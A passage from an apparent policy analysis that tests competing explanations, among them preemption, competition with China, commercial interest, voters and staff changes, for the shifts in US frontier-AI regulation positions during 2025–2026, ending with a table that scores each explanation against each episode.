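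The White House comparison is imperfect because its letter to Utah dates from February, before Mythos, and officials could have changed their minds about the danger by the time they saw a federal draft. But they were still sceptical of strict requirements in June, after Mythos. Unlike the federal bill, HB 286 also required child-protection plans for popular chatbots and let whistleblowers sue. The CCIA comparison is weaker still, because Connecticut's law was much broader than a frontier-safety bill.

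Obernolte might have wanted preemption, or he might have thought the federal government was better equipped to manage the risk. His response to Trahan's November revision, which lets stricter state laws stand, helps distinguish between these motives. Someone who mainly wanted federal expertise could accept the revision, while someone who wanted preemption would lose most of what he had bargained for. Lau and colleagues report that Obernolte had not signed on. That suggests he was bargaining for preemption, though he may instead have objected to the revision's new audit and disclosure duties.

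It is similarly unclear whether two trade groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, would accept the audits without preemption. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) lists both among the supporters of the June draft, but that draft combined audits with preemption.

### China and the security agencies

Competition with China gave officials a reason for both the deregulation and the testing in the Action Plan, which makes it the best explanation for the tests of July 2025. It also fits the form of the later measures. The National Security Agency was already using Mythos to find flaws in government software when officials began discussing reviews in spring 2026, according to The Decoder's *White House briefed Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI on plans*. The June order then had the agency's director decide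 which models it covered.

Görgen (2026), in *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*, points out that the May draft had one compulsory provision, which directed the attorney general to enforce the computer-crime law against people who use AI to break into computers. Görgen finds it striking that these users would face prosecution while the companies that built the models could decline to have them tested. Light-touch advocates had recommended this approach of punishing misuse and leaving developers alone since 2023.

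Competition with China explains the timing less well. Trump gave America's lead in AI as his reason for cancelling the signing of an order in May, but he signed a similar order twelve days later. The lead was presumably much the same by then, so concern about losing it does not explain why he changed course.

The idea of a race also affects the language people use. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) write in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* that in American politics, betting against AI can look unpatriotic, which pushes cautious voices to the margins. An official who worries about dangerous models therefore has a reason to talk about security instead of safety. The paper's method combines expert judgement with computer analysis of wording to score a policy's emphasis on safety and on national security separately. It could show that "security" had replaced "safety" between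 two documents, but not whether officials' fears had changed, because officials can use different words for the same fear.

### Does deregulation make a country safer?

Sacks and Trump both treat speed as a source of security. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice": a country drops its safety rules to win the race and plans to tidy up later. He argues that it weakens national security, because each of the assumptions behind it is false:

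1. **A lead lasts.** Abiri cites figures showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months.
2. **Rules slow developers down a great deal.** He cites a pilot programme in which 67% of participants said that a federal risk-management framework had streamlined their work, and a study that found a 15% rise in funding for financial start-ups in supervised trials.
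3. **Extra speed makes the country safer overall.** He expects deregulation to help hackers and propagandists first, then people who want biological weapons, and eventually to push countries into deploying systems they cannot control.

His first point has held up well. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched the original Mythos on one of the British tests within weeks. But a defender of deregulation can reply that a narrow lead makes delay riskier, since China needs less time to overtake. And if abilities spread that quickly, an American rule will not keep them from a criminal who can download a Chinese model. This reply works against rules for American developers, but not against screening DNA orders, which Abiri also wants and which helps no matter who built the model.

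The evidence on cost is thinner, and neither the pilot nor the trial shows that a compulsory 90-day review would be cheap. The risk-management framework is voluntary, so the companies in the pilot probably favoured it. Financial start-ups in a supervised trial are in a different position from a lab waiting for a licence.

Abiri's description fits the 2025 moratorium, which offered no federal safety rules in return. It fits the Action Plan less well, because the plan kept some security measures while removing other rules. By 2026, most light-touch advocates were defending something closer to the plan.

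### Commercial interest

Investors wanted to protect their start-ups in both 2023 and 2026, so that interest alone cannot explain why positions changed, but having no rules became more damaging. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in June 2026, after the government had forced Anthropic to suspend two models, AI executives who had supported Trump's deregulation called his improvised controls worse than anything Biden had proposed. Their criticism reflected what they had learned about the government and does not necessarily show that they had learned anything about the danger of AI.

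Commercial interest also predicts which measures investors accept. Companies lobbied for a shorter review and signed an accord that let them choose their own auditors. Liability costs more, and a16z's founders have kept opposing it. In July 2024, Andreessen and Horowitz's *The Little Tech Agenda* called bad government policy the greatest threat to start-ups. Two years later, Andreessen said a proposal to hold software developers liable for misuse of their code would be a "kill shot to the industry", according to Asianet Newsable's *a16z’s Marc Andreessen Calls Proposed Developer Liability Rule In The CLARITY Act*. He was talking about cryptocurrency, but the article reports that the proposal's author thought the precedent could extend to AI.

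But financial interest does not determine a person's view of liability. Sacks is also an investor, and he relied on liability to keep the labs careful.

*The People Have Spoken* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025) combined close reading with computer analysis of the submissions for the Action Plan. It found that companies broadly favoured American leadership and light-touch rules, but were "far from monolithic". IFP sorted the recommendations by topic and type of sender, and found that frontier developers tended to write about infrastructure, deregulation and relations with other countries, and to avoid discussing evidence of risks. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already had policies on biological weapons and cyberattacks, so omissions from a company's submission are weak evidence of what it believes.

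*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) looks for industry influence at an earlier stage by coding six Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024 for shared ideas about AI, especially ones that reflect the industry's view of the public interest. This method can identify the ideas that dominated a hearing, but senators may hold such ideas without being influenced by lobbyists. The hearings also took place before most of the changes in position.

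Companies tried to influence policy. Eight of the largest technology companies spent $36 million on lobbying in 2025 before the plan appeared, according to figures from the nonprofit Issue One, reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Nvidia spent 388% more than in the same period of 2024, and OpenAI 44% more. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler) reports that Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million in the 2026 elections, mainly to Republicans. These sums don't show which decisions the money changed.

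### Voters and elections

Nearly all the changes in position came before the elections of 3 November 2026, so the results cannot have caused them, though fear of the results might have. Hendrix cites a survey from early 2026 in which 65% of Americans, including 53% of Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI. The Decoder reports that in the spring, White House officials worried about the political fallout if an AI-enabled cyberattack caused serious damage. That fear depended on both Mythos and the voters, so their effects are hard to separate.

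A Utah primary provides limited evidence on whether supporting AI rules hurt Republicans politically. In June Doug Fiefia, who wrote HB 286, beat a sitting state senator in a Republican primary by 69.5% to 30.5%. Local issues may have decided the race, but the White House's opposition to his bill did not stop him from winning.

Voters' worries do not match the measures very well. Classified tests of hacking ability, for example, would do little to reassure someone worried about electricity bills. In one exit poll, 56% said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The Senate responded on data centres six days after the election, voting 73 to 25 to advance a bill that includes protection for electricity customers from data centres' costs.

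The results are also hard to read as a verdict on AI policy. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that the side backed by crypto and AI super PACs had lost nine of the 12 competitive races with a declared winner on the morning after the vote. But the figures combine the two industries, and Democrats were winning in many places for other reasons.

The elections changed what each side could expect to get. Trahan issued her stricter summary two weeks later, and more than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new AI safety caucus, Lau and colleagues report. None of this shows that any light-touch advocate has changed position because of the elections.

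### Changes of personnel

After Sacks left his post as AI czar, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took over AI policy, according to The Decoder. Mint reports that Bessent feared AI-led attacks on the banking system. The June order gave his department the clearinghouse for software flaws and promised help for community banks, so it reflects the people newly in charge. If Sacks left in March, as most accounts say, Mythos arrived within weeks of his departure, so the timing alone cannot show whether Mythos or the change in leadership mattered more.

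His departure also explains less than it seems to. The Action Plan's tests came out while he was in office, so his presence had not prevented voluntary testing. His access to the president evidently mattered more than his job, since after he left he persuaded Trump to cancel the May signing, which surprised Wiles and Bessent.

Formal structure has also been a poor guide to who oversees the testing office. The office is an independent division of the Commerce Department, but in November PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. By then the administration had renamed the testing office the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

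Staff turnover cannot explain why Ball and Obernolte changed their positions, because each is an individual. It is also unlikely to explain a16z's change, because Collin McCune and Matt Perault helped write the firm's 2025 submission and were still explaining its policy in 2026.

### The explanations against the episodes

The table covers episodes in which a position or policy changed. It leaves out the 2023 letters, the capture argument and the fight over Biden's order, which set the starting positions, and American objections to the EU's Code, which are evidence of continuity. "Supported" means the evidence fits an explanation, though there may be other causes. "Contradicted" means the timing or the person's conduct counts against the explanation as a main cause.

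| Episode | Dangerous abilities | Preemption | China and security agencies | Commercial interest | Voters | Personnel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball supports SB 53, 2025 | Supported | Contradicted | Undetermined | Undetermined | Undetermined | Contradicted |
| Tests in the Action Plan, July 2025 | Undetermined | Contradicted | Supported | Undetermined | Undetermined | Undetermined |
| a16z's roadmap, probably by April 2026 | Undetermined | Supported | Undetermined | Supported | Undetermined | Contradicted |
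| Voluntary pre-release access, June 2026 | Supported | Contradicted | Supported | Supported | Undetermined | Supported |
| Obernolte sponsors the FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Undetermined | Supported | Undetermined | Undetermined | Undetermined | Contradicted |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Supported | Undetermined | Undetermined | Supported | Undetermined | Undetermined |
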